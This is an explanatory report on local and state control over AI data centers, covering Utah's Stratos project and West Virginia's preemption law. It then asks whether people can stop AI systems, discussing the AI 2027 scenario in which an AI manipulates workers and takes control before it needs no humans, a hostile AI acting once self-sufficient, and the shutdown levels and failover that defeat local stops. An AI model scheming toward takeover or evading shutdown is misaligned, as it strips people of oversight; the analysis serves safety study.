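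Even so, after Google announced plans for a data center in the town of Buffalo, the Putnam County commission passed a resolution in September saying it expects developers to pay their full utility costs, protect water, and limit light and noise. A resident, Jordan Charbonneau, welcomed the resolution but said that the state law left her with "not a lot of faith" that such resolutions would mean anything. Her own problem is a gas pipeline whose route crosses her family's farm in Putnam County to supply a data center in neighboring Mason County (Johnson, 2026, *Data center construction continues despite local pushback*). Repealing House Bill 2014 wouldn't help her much, because Putnam County has no vote on what Mason County builds.

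### Who approved Stratos?

Stratos is a proposed data center and power complex in Box Elder County, Utah. Its original project area covered 40,000 acres, or about 62 square miles. The Daily Herald puts its planned power plant at 7.5 to 9 gigawatts, about double what the state consumes.

The state body that approved the Stratos data center project is the Military Installation Development Authority (MIDA), which Utah's legislature created in 2007 to develop land near military bases. Lawmakers later let it oversee large economic projects (UPR, *How Utah policy changes cleared a path for Stratos data center project*). MIDA can borrow money, levy taxes and decide how owners use land inside its project areas, much as a city can, but its board is not elected. The governor appoints five of the seven voting members, and the leaders of the two houses of the legislature appoint one each (Knox and Cabrera,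 2026, *5 things to know about MIDA*).

The governor's economic development office sent the Stratos project to MIDA in January 2026 because a data center of that size could have military uses. On April 24 MIDA's board voted five times on the project in about an hour, unanimously each time. Draft minutes from MIDA (2026) show that the board adopted the plan, a land use code, an agreement with the developer, an energy tax and an agreement with the county. The board could have set the energy tax as high as 6% but chose 0.5% to compete with other states.

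According to the minutes, the plan still could not take effect without Box Elder County's consent, and the county could expect about $30 million a year from the first phase and $108 million once the complex was finished. On May 4 the county commissioners consented in front of hundreds of protesters, and under Utah law they could not withdraw that consent.

One of the commissioners, Lee Perry, now says they had limited ability to block the project because the county had no rules for data centers and had never zoned much of its land, according to KSL's *After Stratos controversy, Box Elder County leaders ban big data centers*. That may be true of a data center built without MIDA, but the commissioners could have refused MIDA's plan and the tax terms and special land use code that came with it.

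After the vote, few officials accepted responsibility. Perry told UPR that the county had turned the project over to MIDA. Governor Spencer Cox, who appoints most of MIDA's voting board, said, "I don't have control over that entity." By August, Cox was calling the process "not good" and wanted the governor's office to have a bigger role (*Box Elder data center process was ‘not good,’ Gov. Cox says*, The Salt Lake Tribune, 2026).

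### What Box Elder residents have left

Opponents tried to put the commissioners' two resolutions to a referendum, but the county attorney, Stephen Hadfield, rejected the applications. According to KUER (2026), the county reasoned that the commissioners had only carried out existing law, which voters can't overturn by referendum, and that the commissioners' consent was irrevocable anyway. The opponents appealed, and by mid-September the case was before a state judge. The Salt Lake Tribune's *A fight over one word could help decide whether Box Elder voters* (2026) says the word "irrevocable" could decide it.

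A second lawsuit challenges the law behind that word. Alliance for Better Utah's *Better Utah Takes Legal Action Against MIDA* (2026) announces the suit, in which the nonprofit and five residents argue that MIDA is an unelected body with powers the state constitution never authorized. According to Cabrera (2026), in *Nonprofit's lawsuit challenges not only Stratos Project, but MIDA's code*, the plaintiffs also say the legislature can regulate the power Utah's constitution gives citizens to challenge laws by referendum, but can't eliminate it by making a county's consent permanent. If they win, the ruling could affect MIDA's other projects too.

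Stratos also needs water, and here residents have a formal way to object. The state engineer, Teresa Wilhelmsen, decides who may use Utah's water and for what. The developer, O'Leary Digital, withdrew its first application in May, after opponents had filed nearly 4,000 protests against it. Those protests didn't carry over to the new application, so opponents had to file again, at $15 a protest. They filed more than 900 by the December 1 deadline, and Utah's wildlife agency filed one. Thousands of people signed on to the new protests, so the lower count doesn't mean that opposition collapsed.

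Wilhelmsen can consider whether enough water is available, whether the project is feasible and whether it would harm the public welfare. Critics of a bill in this year's legislative session told lawmakers that it would narrow the public welfare test. A decision could take up to 18 months, and either side can then go to court, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Protest period over Stratos Project water rights ends, so what happens next?* (2026).

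The water at stake is about 987 acre-feet a year, or 880,000 gallons a day. The developer argues that this isn't new consumption because ranches already use the water. The Utah Governor's Office's *Frequently Asked Questions Stratos Project Area* compares the ongoing demand to that of a large office complex. If each office worker uses 15 gallons a day, a complex would need nearly 60,000 workers to use that much.

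Politicians involved in the project also lost elections. Perry and another commissioner, Boyd Bingham, lost Republican primaries in June, and KSL reports that Stratos was a factor. Stuart Adams, the state senate president who chaired MIDA's board, is leaving the legislature after losing his election. On December 2 the county commissioners banned, in the areas they govern directly, data centers that use at least 10 megawatts of power or 10 acre-feet of water a year. They also zoned the land that had been unzoned. Neither measure applies to Stratos, whose first phase alone would be 150 times the size limit.

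Public anger did change the project, mostly through state politicians. In June the investor Kevin O'Leary agreed to halve the project area to 20,000 acres after an appeal from Adams. The developer also limited the first phase of the power plant to 1.5 gigawatts and says its new plans take account of Cox's feedback.

Construction has not started. In July, MIDA said it was on pause while it waited for permit requests, though O'Leary said design work was "full steam ahead", according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Designing the Box Elder County data center is ‘full steam ahead’* (2026). KSL's *Box Elder County data center plans quietly edging ahead* reported on October 1 that engineering and environmental studies were under way and that three lawsuits were pending. The state still has to rule on air pollution and water, and a draft air permit would bring another 30 days of public comment.

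Residents of Box Elder County would have lost their vote regardless of how many jobs the project created. The developer expects 2,000 permanent jobs, or one for every 4.5 megawatts at 9 gigawatts. A project with ten times as many would have gone through the same board, and the county's consent would have been just as irrevocable. Residents lost power to a state authority and a developer, and machines played no part in that.

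### Suing the town

Even where state law leaves the decision to a town, a refusal can be expensive to defend. In September 2025 the board of Saline Township, a rural community near Ann Arbor, Michigan, refused to rezone farmland for a data center. Within days the developer, Related Digital, sued in state court, accusing the township of violating a Michigan law that forbids towns to completely exclude a type of land use if there is a demonstrated need for it in the area.

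The township settled in October, letting the project go ahead in return for conditions on the site and money for local services. Because it settled, no judge decided whether a small township has to allow a data center. OpenAI and Oracle then announced the site as part of Stargate, their data center program.

Residents of a town in this position can ask to join the case or press the board to keep fighting, but the board has to find the money. Representative Rob Bresnahan, a Pennsylvania Republican, describes the choice as approving a project that constituents don't want or draining the budget on a lawsuit. Bresnahan proposed a bill in June 2026 to change the odds. Ripon Advance's *Bresnahan’s Local Control Protection Act addresses data center development* (2026) lists three main provisions:

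1. Developers could not sue a town or county in federal court for refusing a data center, as long as it had documented its reasons.
2. Federal agencies could not approve permits for a data center while its developer was challenging a local zoning refusal in any court.
3. A developer that wanted federal incentives for an approved project would have to sign an enforceable agreement to benefit the community.

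The first provision would not have helped Saline Township, because Related Digital sued in a state court. The second might have helped if the project needed a federal permit, because a developer in a hurry would then have to choose between its lawsuit and its permit.

Congressman Sam Liccardo's *New Bipartisan Bill Will Empower Communities Facing Data Center Development* (2026) announces the House version of another bill, the Data Center Community Empowerment Act, which would give communities independent technical advice with support from the Department of Energy. A county could use that advice to check a developer's water or electricity figures before voting. It might have helped Box Elder County's commissioners, who faced a 9-gigawatt proposal and had no data center rules of their own.

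Neither bill, as its sponsors describe it, would restore zoning powers that a state has taken away, so Putnam County could get excellent advice about Google's plans and still have no power to act on it.

### Federal land and the cell tower precedent

A county's zoning code generally doesn't bind the federal government on federal land. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to speed up federal permits for data centers and open federal sites to them. The Department of Energy then named four of its own sites: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina.

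On federal land, the federal agency chooses the developer and writes the lease. Neighbors can't block the project through a rezoning vote, but they can comment on any environmental review the agency holds or challenge it in court. A private operator would usually still need air and water permits, which states often issue. Beyond making federal land available, an executive order can do little more than speed up federal agencies. Only Congress could override county zoning on private land across the country.

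Congress has done something like that before, as Christian Britschgi points out in Reason, a libertarian magazine. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 limited what towns could do about cell towers. A town can still decide where a tower goes, but under the act it must:

- decide within a reasonable time, which federal regulators later set at 150 days for most new towers
- put any refusal in writing and support it with substantial evidence
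- avoid unreasonable discrimination between competing phone companies
- leave some way for companies to provide service
- ignore the environmental effects of radio emissions that meet federal limits.

A company that thinks a town has broken these rules has 30 days to sue. The rule on radiation shows how much a law like this can restrict a debate. Residents can raise worries about radiation at the hearing, but the town can't refuse the tower for that reason if its emissions are within the limits. A similar law for data centers could let towns argue about noise and fences but forbid them to consider electricity demand or AI itself.

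The argument for overriding towns was stronger for cell towers than it is for data centers. A phone network needs towers close to its users, so a town that refuses all of them leaves a gap in coverage. One county's refusal of a data center cuts nobody off, because a data center can serve people hundreds of miles away. Congress would have to show that refusals were adding up to a national shortage. Refusals haven't done so yet, since only about three weeks' worth of data center growth faces delays from local moratoria.

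### Making power on site

A developer that builds its own power plant can avoid many of the public hearings that state utility commissions hold. A bill proposed by Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, would also reduce federal regulation of data centers that supply their own power, according to Britschgi.

One of the main purposes of the hearings is to protect other customers from paying for the data center. Losing the hearings matters less when a site has no grid connection, because it doesn't need new transmission lines at those customers' expense. Utah's governor's office makes this argument for Stratos, which would produce all its own power. But the site would still affect its neighbors, because a gas plant pollutes the air and may need a pipeline, like the one that crosses Charbonneau's farm.

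Whoever issues air permits then makes the main official decision, as happened with xAI's turbines in Mississippi. In Texas, two environmental groups have sued the data center developer Vantage and its power supplier VoltaGrid in federal court. Law360's *AI Data Centers Accused Of Skirting Enviro Permits In Texas* summarizes their claim that the companies used fast-track permits meant for minor polluters, even though the projects would use as much power as a fifth of San Antonio's homes.

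The developers had already avoided some of the review that a grid customer faces. If the groups are right, the developers also avoided the closer review that a major polluter faces. Residents can still sue, but that takes more money and legal help than turning up at a public hearing. Cotton's proposal would make air permits more important, even if it didn't change them, because they would be one of the few decisions left for residents to contest.

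### Under the sea and in orbit

Some sites have no local voters. The Chinese company Highlander, for example, has put a commercial data center under the sea. Close to shore, the coastal country decides what a company may put on the seabed. Depending on the country, people who fish there or live near where the data center's cable comes ashore may have a say, but the data center has no next-door neighbors to object to its noise.

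Data centers in orbit don't have even those neighbors. The startup Starcloud launched a satellite carrying one of Nvidia's H100 chips in November 2025. In January 2026 SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to approve as many as a million satellites that would work as data centers. The FCC licenses American satellites to use radio frequencies, and the Federal Aviation Administration licenses the launches. Anyone can file comments with the FCC, but a county board can refuse only things on the ground, such as an antenna site.

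Starcloud's single chip is tiny compared with a data center like Colossus 2. But if SpaceX or another company builds anything close to what it has proposed, the result would be the clearest case of a machine site that people can't enter, even for an inspection or under a court order.

A data center in orbit would still be subject to the law. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes countries responsible for what their companies do in space and requires them to authorize and supervise it. The United States could demand the same access to an AI model running in orbit as to one running in Ohio, because the developer and its staff would still be on Earth.

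### Will more states override their towns?

Britschgi thinks more state preemption is unlikely. Housing advocates have had some success moving decisions from towns to states, because towns have stronger reasons to block new homes and state lawmakers care more about growth. The same approach would once have looked promising for data centers. Britschgi notes that polls a year earlier had found most people uninterested in them and the rest evenly split. Now large majorities oppose a data center nearby, and governors who used to welcome the industry are restricting it.

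Events in Utah support this view. The legislature expanded MIDA's powers before most residents had heard of the agency, and lawmakers are now planning bills to limit data centers further. A politician who proposed another project like Stratos this winter would know what happened to Perry, Bingham and Adams.

Public anger may stop the next preemption law without repealing an old one. West Virginia's House Bill 2014 passed in 2025, before public opinion turned, and it remains in force. The February vote against more local control came when opposition was already growing. Repeal needs a majority in both houses, and the law stays in force if legislators do nothing. Where states acted early, residents may have to live with rules that their legislators would be afraid to propose today.

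The federal government is also friendlier to the industry than many states are. On August 31, Trump wrote that communities should reject data centers only if they want to be "backwards and poor". *Daily on Energy* (Patteson and Merino, 2026) reported that Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, remained firmly opposed to a pause in November. Opposing a national pause is easier than forcing data centers on unwilling towns, because members of Congress have voters in those towns too.

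### Do refused projects move somewhere else?

A refusal can end, move or delay a project. Saline Township's refusal delayed one by a few weeks. To show that a project had moved, a researcher would have to match it with a later project from the same developer, ideally for the same customer and of a similar size. An announcement in the next county isn't enough, because developers often consider several places at once and might have built in both.

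Knox and Cabrera describe a project that moved, although it was a hotel rather than a building for machines. MIDA wanted to build it on open land at Park City, Utah. The city protected the land, but MIDA took its plans to neighboring Wasatch County, which had approached it about working together. The hotel now has 381 rooms, and the county manager is pleased with the tax revenue.

A data center could move in the same way, and the worry is that it would leave a county with public hearings and building inspectors for one without them. A developer refused in Virginia could go to West Virginia, where a certified project faces no rezoning vote or local inspection and its documents are less likely to become public.

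Developers don't seem to choose sites mainly for weak local control. In November 2025, months after West Virginia passed House Bill 2014, The Intelligencer counted seven data centers in the state and more than 650 in Virginia, where counties vote on rezoning. It was too early to judge the law, and Virginia had a long head start, but developers also need fast network connections, electricity and workers. MIDA's director cited a gas pipeline, fiber networks and an educated workforce as reasons for choosing the Stratos site.

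A project can also start in a place with few rules, even if no other town has refused it. Stratos came to a county that had left much of its land unzoned. Perry now says every city and county in Utah should adopt a data center policy before a developer arrives. As more of them do, developers will find it easier to identify the places that haven't, many of which will be rural counties with few planners and little money for lawyers.

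## Does AI's need for human hands still give people power over it?

Even a data center that no town could block needs people after it opens. Chips break, pumps wear out, and somebody has to keep the electricity or fuel coming. This suggests a limit on gradual disempowerment, because as long as people repair, power and supply the machines, AI can't keep running without human cooperation, and anyone who relies on AI has a reason to keep those people willing to work. Kulveit and colleagues would call this a form of implicit alignment, which would disappear if robots could do the repairs.

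Doing necessary work doesn't automatically give people power, though. Workers have power over an employer if the employer would soon miss their work and can't easily replace them or get a court to order them back.

### What AI would have to do for itself

Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, has defined the point at which this dependence would end. In January 2026 she described a "completely self-sufficient AI population" in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. It would consist of AI systems and the chips, power plants, factories and robots that support them, and it could keep copying itself indefinitely even if every human died.

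Such a population would need robots to maintain its power supply and buildings just to keep running. It could grow at first by making its software more efficient and fitting more copies on the same chips. Eventually it would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build more data centers and power plants.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and robotics, disagree about when this might happen. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within 10 years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His middle estimate is 50 years, with a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

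Cotra believes that software limits today's robots more than their bodies do, so better AI would make existing robots much more useful. Lee doubts that robot bodies are good enough. Human hands are full of touch sensors, and a human body can work for decades. A robot that goes back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor isn't worth buying. Repair robots also need repairs, so they could sustain a data center only if they did more repair work than they required.

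How many workers robots could replace depends heavily on how long the robots last. Cotra puts current production of humanoid robots in the thousands or tens of thousands. If production started at 10,000 a year and doubled annually, it would pass 10 million a year after a decade. That could be enough to replace a great many workers if the robots lasted for years, but not if they lasted for weeks.

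Lee also points out that much of the knowledge needed to make chips isn't written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra replies that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI on what those workers know, and that a sufficiently capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

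### How long would 100,000 chips last?

Published failure rates give a rough idea of how long a data center's chips would last without repairs. Estimates often start from Meta's 2024 report on training its Llama 3 model with 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips. In 54 days, 148 faults in the chips and 72 in their memory interrupted the training. TrendForce cites an estimate, based on those figures, that about 9% of chips would fail each year.

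At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would lose about 25 a day. After three years without repairs, about 76% of the chips would still work. But AI servers commonly hold eight chips each, and if the failures were spread at random, only about 11% of servers would still have all eight working.

Meta has since published a lower rate. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers in a training job on about 32,000 chips. Faults in the chips and their memory caused 31% of these, which works out to 3.3% of chips a year if each server held eight chips. Meta recorded some chip faults under another heading, so the true figure could be as high as 5%.

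A smaller cluster of newer chips did worse. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers 504 of Nvidia's B200 chips over 55 days and identifies 10 failures in the chips or the connections between them, a rate of about 13% a year. With so few failures, the true rate could easily be half that or nearly double.

| Source of the rate | Chips failing per year | Lost per day, out of 100,000 | Chips working after three years | Servers with all eight chips working |
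|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 9% | 25 | 76% | 11% |
| Salpekar and colleagues | 3.3% | 9 | 91% | 45% |
| Lablup | 13% | 36 | 67% | 4% |

The table probably overstates the losses, because all three rates count faults rather than dead chips. *Leto* (2026) cites a study of 19 large training jobs at the Chinese company ByteDance, in which restarting the job on the same hardware fixed 22.7% of failures. In another study, of 256 chips, restarting fixed 73%. Lablup lists a standard remedy for each kind of error its software detected in those 10 failures, and every remedy is a restart or reset that software could do without a technician.

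The last column is also a strict measure. A server with seven working chips can still do useful work, and an AI system that couldn't get new hardware would have good reason to use it.

Some evidence suggests that AI chips can last much longer than three years. Goedecke cites the head of Amazon's cloud business, who said in February 2026 that the business had never retired a server with Nvidia's A100 chips, which went on sale in 2020. Google has said that some of its own AI chips were still running after eight years. But both companies employ people to repair their servers, so these examples show how long the hardware lasts with maintenance.

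Chip failures alone would give people little immediate power over an AI system. Even if 9% of its chips failed each year, more than half would still work after seven years, provided that they didn't fail faster as they aged.

### What would fail sooner?

The largest training jobs would run into trouble first, because they usually need every chip working at once. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a job on 100,000 chips would suffer a failure every 18 minutes. Restarting takes up to 10 minutes, which would leave the chips doing useful work only 44% of the time.

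Software can solve much of that problem without human help. Meta's new method restarts only the affected group of servers while the others keep running, which raises the useful share to 80%. *SIGMA* (2025), which describes a system with around 2,000 AI chips, reports that software automatically recovered from 43% of hardware failures in March 2025 and 98% in July. The software did not repair the broken servers, which mostly had to wait for outside companies to fix them.

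Spare parts would run out much sooner than working chips. Lablup's cluster had 63 servers, including three spares. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2 to 5% a month at IBM, with many failures requiring repair by the supplier. If those rates refer to servers, a cluster like Lablup's would use up its three spares in one to two and a half months. After that, each broken server would reduce the AI's computing power.

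**Network** failures would interrupt training often but destroy little hardware. *MCCL* (2026) gives the example of 100,000 chips whose network links each last five years on average, in which case the first link would fail in less than half an hour. But links can be far more reliable. At the Chinese company Alibaba, only 0.057% of the links between servers and switches failed each month, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). At that rate, about 98% would survive three years.

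**Cooling and power** are more serious weaknesses because a single failure can stop a whole building. Cooling caused only 2 of the 678 interruptions in Meta's job on 32,000 chips, but people were maintaining the equipment. A rack that turns 120 kilowatts of electricity into heat could overheat within minutes if its coolant stopped flowing. Backup generators typically have one to a few days of fuel on site. A data center with its own gas plant can keep running if the grid fails, but it still needs piped gas and mechanics for its turbines.

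Even Microsoft's undersea data center, which nobody entered, relied on people on shore for its electricity. The workers whose absence would disrupt AI soonest may therefore be at power stations or pipeline companies rather than in data centers.

### Robot factories built by people

AI might need more human labor before it needs less. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Davidson and MacAskill of Forethought, an organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes an "industrial explosion" in which machines build factories that make more machines. It divides the process into three phases. AI first directs human workers, then machines build more machines without human workers, and finally factories build things atom by atom. People could in principle stop the process during the first phase by refusing to work.

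AI 2027, a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, describes how people might lose that chance. In its darker ending, the United States and China set up special economic zones in 2028, waive the usual rules there, and let AI plan production. People who have lost their jobs move to the zones for very high pay. The AI uses phones and augmented-reality glasses to tell them how to build each factory. By the end of the year, the zones produce a million robots a month, and by 2029 people realize that the economy no longer depends on humans.

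In this scenario, people lose control while the AI still needs their labor. In December 2027 the AI avoids an open coup because people could probably still "pull the plug". The scenario describes that month as probably the last in which they had a plausible chance of controlling their future. People keep building factories for much of 2028. They never strike, because the AI pays them well, advises their politicians and has convinced nearly everyone that it is on their side.

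The scenario is a forecast written as a story, and it also has an ending in which people stay in control. But it shows a weakness in the argument that AI's need for human hands gives people power over it, because people have to see a reason to stop working before they can use that power. Cotra acknowledges a similar problem in her newsletter, that AI could take over and stay in control while still depending on people for important physical tasks.

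AI's dependence on people might still protect their lives. An AI that killed everyone before it could maintain its own hardware would also destroy itself. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that a hostile AI could act against humans as early as 2030, once it had automated enough of the economy to survive without them. People could lose most of their political power well before then.

### Could technicians use this power?

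Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on the work of tens of millions of people. That is too many for an AI company to coerce or bribe, but also too many to organize. They work in different industries and countries, and most probably don't think of themselves as working for AI.

Cotra wants researchers to track how many human workers AI still needs. If the number fell to a few thousand or a few hundred, a hostile AI might get by with people it had threatened or won over. Human labor could therefore stop being a reliable check on AI long before robots did all the work. Lee thinks the number will stay high because machines will leave small jobs for people in many places. If AI needs material from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine to do whatever the machines can't.

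Technicians who replace chips would have little leverage in a strike. In a month without repairs, a data center with 100,000 chips would lose about 750 of them at the Llama 3 rate, or less than 1%. Even if each were in a different server, 94% of the servers would be unaffected. The company could wait, hire contractors or move some of the work to another data center. Electricians and cooling engineers would have more leverage because their absence could affect the whole building, though perhaps only when something broke.

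Workers who build data centers may have the most power over AI. A company planning to double its computing power can't do so if electricians refuse to wire the new buildings, and Meta says skilled workers are already scarce. These workers could slow AI's growth more easily than they could stop existing AI.

### What the dockworkers won

American dockworkers have already used a strike to limit automation. On October 1, 2024, about 45,000 members of the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) stopped work at ports from Maine to Texas, demanding higher pay and protection from machines that could replace them. Container ships began to queue almost at once, because a port can't put off its work the way a data center can put off repairs.

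The strike lasted three days. Employers agreed to raise pay by 62% over six years, and the two sides postponed the dispute over automation. They settled it in January 2025, a week before the union could have gone on strike again. Members ratified the contract in February, and it runs until September 2030.

The contract continues a ban on fully automated terminals and on equipment that works without any human involvement. Employers can introduce partly automated equipment only if they agree with the union on staffing and worker protections. An East Coast port company therefore can't simply copy a terminal that runs without dockworkers, even if the technology is ready and would save money.

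This is good evidence that workers can keep people inside a site designed for machines. But the dockworkers were unusual in that they already had a strong union, worked at ports that shippers couldn't easily avoid, and acted while the ports still needed them. Data center technicians are fewer and more scattered, and many work for contractors. If robots such as those Meta is testing become good enough to do their work, technicians who organize later will have less bargaining power.

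The government also has some control over strikes. President Joe Biden could have asked a court to suspend that strike for 80 days under the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, but he chose not to. A president who considered AI essential to national security might do so if power workers walked out at the largest data centers.

### Do owners or states hold the real power?

Owners decide what the machines are for, and they can dismiss a repair technician who refuses an order. On this view, the argument about buildings has the wrong focus, because a company with too much power would still have too much if it replaced its robots with a thousand obedient employees.

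The reply is that a company with a thousand employees can't count on all of them to obey. If it decided to keep an AI system running in defiance of a court order, it would need the people who maintain the power and cooling to cooperate. If robots did that work, it would need far fewer people. Automating a building can therefore increase its owner's power even though the owner already controlled it. This reply works best when employees can tell that something is wrong, because a technician who doesn't know what a server is running has no reason to refuse to repair it.

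States have power over both groups. They can cut off electricity, restrict chip exports or seize a data center, but competition with each other makes them reluctant to use these powers. If workers in one country refused to build robot factories, a rival that could force its workers to cooperate might get ahead. Davidson and MacAskill discuss why authoritarian governments might have an advantage in an industrial explosion, and whether one could win it after losing the race to develop the most capable AI.

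Owners and states could also gain the most. If AI remains under human control, Astral Codex Ten predicts that power will by default go to a few dozen technology leaders and members of the US executive branch. Most people would then lose influence to other people rather than to AI.

Kulveit and colleagues don't think owners would necessarily keep that influence. AI systems may work too fast, and on too large a scale, for people to supervise them closely, and some might in effect own themselves. An owner who had replaced every technician with a robot would then have only volunteers to send into the building, and would have given up the same protection as everyone else.

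### Would people resist in time?

Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment describe how one loss of influence leads to another but leave out much of what people do when a technology threatens them. *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička's August 2026 critique, argues that these reactions could slow the process down. It also argues that the accounts treat people as onlookers and predict much the same outcome in countries with very different laws and politics.

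Jedlička's historical examples include the English textile workers known as Luddites, who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm workers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. A recent example is the Writers Guild of America, which demanded rules on the use of AI in 2023. Jedlička adds that AI now threatens many highly skilled workers, who may be better able to organize than earlier victims of automation.

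The dockworkers' contract and the votes against data centers support this criticism. A convincing account of gradual disempowerment has to explain why reactions like these would fail, rather than assume that people won't react.

Kulveit and colleagues expect that unions will lose leverage and that people will invest less in learning a skill once they think machines will soon replace it. If young people stopped training as data center technicians, human experts could become scarce before the robots were fully ready, which would give companies even more reason to finish developing them.

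The disagreement is therefore largely about timing, and neither side can settle it in advance. Jedlička notes that the machine-breakers often had only a brief effect and that a failed revolt can strengthen the people in power.

Jedlička also suggests that workers whose livelihoods depend on AI could defend it politically, alongside the companies that employ them. These workers might include the technicians and electricians with the most direct physical power over the machines. The dockworkers also depended on the industry they shut down, and they demanded better pay and a guarantee that they could keep working in it.

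## Can people on the spot stop an AI system?

Someone in a data center can nearly always stop the computers in the room, by cutting their power if nothing else works. But the AI system may keep running, because operators often run copies of it in several places. The people who can stop every copy are mostly software engineers, who may never have visited any of the buildings.

### From one task to a whole building

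People can interrupt a running system at four levels:

| Level | What stops | Who can act | Does it help to be at the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | One job, such as an AI agent's assignment | The user or the developer | No |
| Scheduler | Every job on a group of machines | Administrators with the right login | Rarely |
| Network | Contact with the outside world | Network engineers, or anyone who can unplug the cables | Yes, if remote access fails |
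| Power | Every machine on the circuit | Site staff, electricians and sometimes firefighters | Yes |

Canceling a task affects nobody else, so users do it often. But somebody has to notice the problem and find the right task, and an agent may already have passed parts of its work to other agents. In a report for the AI safety organization Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) recommend giving an AI system only the permissions it needs for its task. That would also leave less to track down if something went wrong.

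The scheduler is the software that assigns work to machines. With one command, an administrator can use it to cancel jobs on thousands of computers, from anywhere with a secure connection. A technician who replaces cables usually has no login for the scheduler.

Cutting the network isolates the computers but leaves them running. An agent could no longer send emails, but a training job that needed nothing from outside could continue for days.

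Cutting the power stops a machine even if its software ignores every command. Many server rooms have an emergency power-off button near an exit, for use in a fire. The button shuts down everything in the room, and in a data center that rents out space, some of those machines may belong to other companies. The owner of such a building controls the power but often can't see what its tenants are running, and tenants can only cancel their own jobs.

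Chin and colleagues describe control as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. A technician beside the power-off button can intervene, but can't see what the model is doing and probably has no authority to decide. The developer's engineers may be able to do all three from a thousand miles away, as long as their remote access works.

### Why a local stop may not last

Data centers have batteries that take over almost instantly when the grid fails, and generators that start before the batteries run down. A utility that disconnects such a site may therefore not stop its computers until the fuel runs out. In July 2024 a fault on a Virginia power line caused data centers to switch to backup power, and about 1,500 megawatts of demand left the grid almost at once. To stop the computers immediately, someone has to cut the power between the batteries and the racks, which usually means going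 inside.

Operators also protect services by moving work between sites, as AOL did so that it could leave a data center without staff. South Korea's plans for its government computers show how quickly a service can reappear somewhere else. 국가인공지능전략위원회's *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), a report by the country's national AI strategy committee, proposes these targets:

| Kind of system | Time to restore service | Method |
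|---|---|---|
| Core national systems, such as resident registration | At most 1 hour | Two sites run the service at the same time |
| Essential public services, such as disease reporting | 3 to 12 hours | A second site waits on standby |
| Important office systems, such as budgeting | 1 to 5 days | Staff rebuild the service elsewhere from copied data |

The middle column also shows roughly how long a local shutdown would last. If someone cut the power to a core system at one site, the other site would keep running, and most users might not notice. The interior ministry announced a one-hour recovery target for the most important systems in October (최, 2026, *공공정보시스템 1시간내 복구...국정자원 대전센터 폐쇄*).

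Protection of this kind is expensive. For 2026 the committee listed 212 billion won to run 13 systems at two sites each, and 94 billion won to copy the data of another 121. That is about 16 billion won per system for the strongest protection and less than 1 billion for the weakest. Governments and companies will therefore reserve the strongest protection for the services they most need to keep running, and those services will be the hardest to stop from any one building.

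AI services suit this approach well, because a finished model is a set of files that the operator can copy to any site with suitable chips. A training job that fills a single site is easier to stop locally, but engineers regularly save its progress, so they could resume it if they had another site of similar size.

### How Facebook locked itself out

On October 4, 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp disappeared from the internet for about six hours. Facebook (2021) explains that during routine maintenance, an engineer's command meant to check the capacity of the company's private network disconnected all its data centers. Software that should have blocked the command had a bug.

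The disconnection caused another failure. Facebook's smaller sites, which help the rest of the internet find its servers, are programmed to withdraw their own addresses when they lose contact with the main data centers, and they all did so at once. The servers were still running, but nobody could reach them. Facebook's engineers couldn't either, because their remote access and many of their repair tools depended on the same network.

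Facebook had to send engineers to the sites, where they needed time to get through security. The company had also deliberately made its routers and other hardware difficult to modify, even for someone standing next to them. Bisnow, a property news service, reported that one of the sites was in Santa Clara, California, and suggested that the incident should interest an industry planning for fewer people on site.

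The engineers also had to restore service carefully. Power use at individual data centers had fallen by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return of traffic could have damaged electrical equipment or caused new crashes. Facebook credits the fairly smooth recovery to its "storm" drills, in which it deliberately takes a service, a data center or a whole region offline, though it had never practiced losing the entire network.

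One remote command had cut off every data center, and the company could undo it only by sending people in past guards and locked doors. Someone who needed to stop the machines by hand would face the same barriers, but their job would be easier once inside, because cutting the power takes less skill than repairing a router's settings.

Facebook argued that its security was worth the slower recovery, because break-ins are a daily threat and it hoped such outages would be rare. An operator can reduce delays in an emergency, without relaxing strict rules at the gate, by keeping a few authorized people inside.

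### The Daejeon fire

In 2025, South Korea's government lost far more than six hours of service after a fire at its data center in Daejeon, which ran 709 systems for ministries and other public bodies. On September 26, workers were moving lithium-ion batteries from a server room to the basement to make a battery fire less likely to spread to the servers. At about 8:15 p.m., one of the batteries threw off sparks and set the room on fire.

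Power to the burning room stayed on until 11:02 p.m. Between 2:50 and 6:20 the next morning, officials shut down all the systems in the building. The fire had disabled the air conditioning and they feared the servers would overheat, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Proactive Shutdown to Safeguard Information Systems*. The fire itself destroyed only 96 of the 647 systems that officials had counted as down at that stage, according to The Asia Business Daily's *As of the morning of the 29th, 47 out of 647 systems*. The rest, about 85%, were down because of the shutdown or the loss of shared equipment.

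Restoring them took until the end of the year:

| Date | Systems restored |
|---|---|
| September 29, 2025 | 47 of the 647 then counted |
| October 31 | 631 of 709, including all 40 with top priority |
| November 14 | 693 of 709 |
| December 30 | All 709 |

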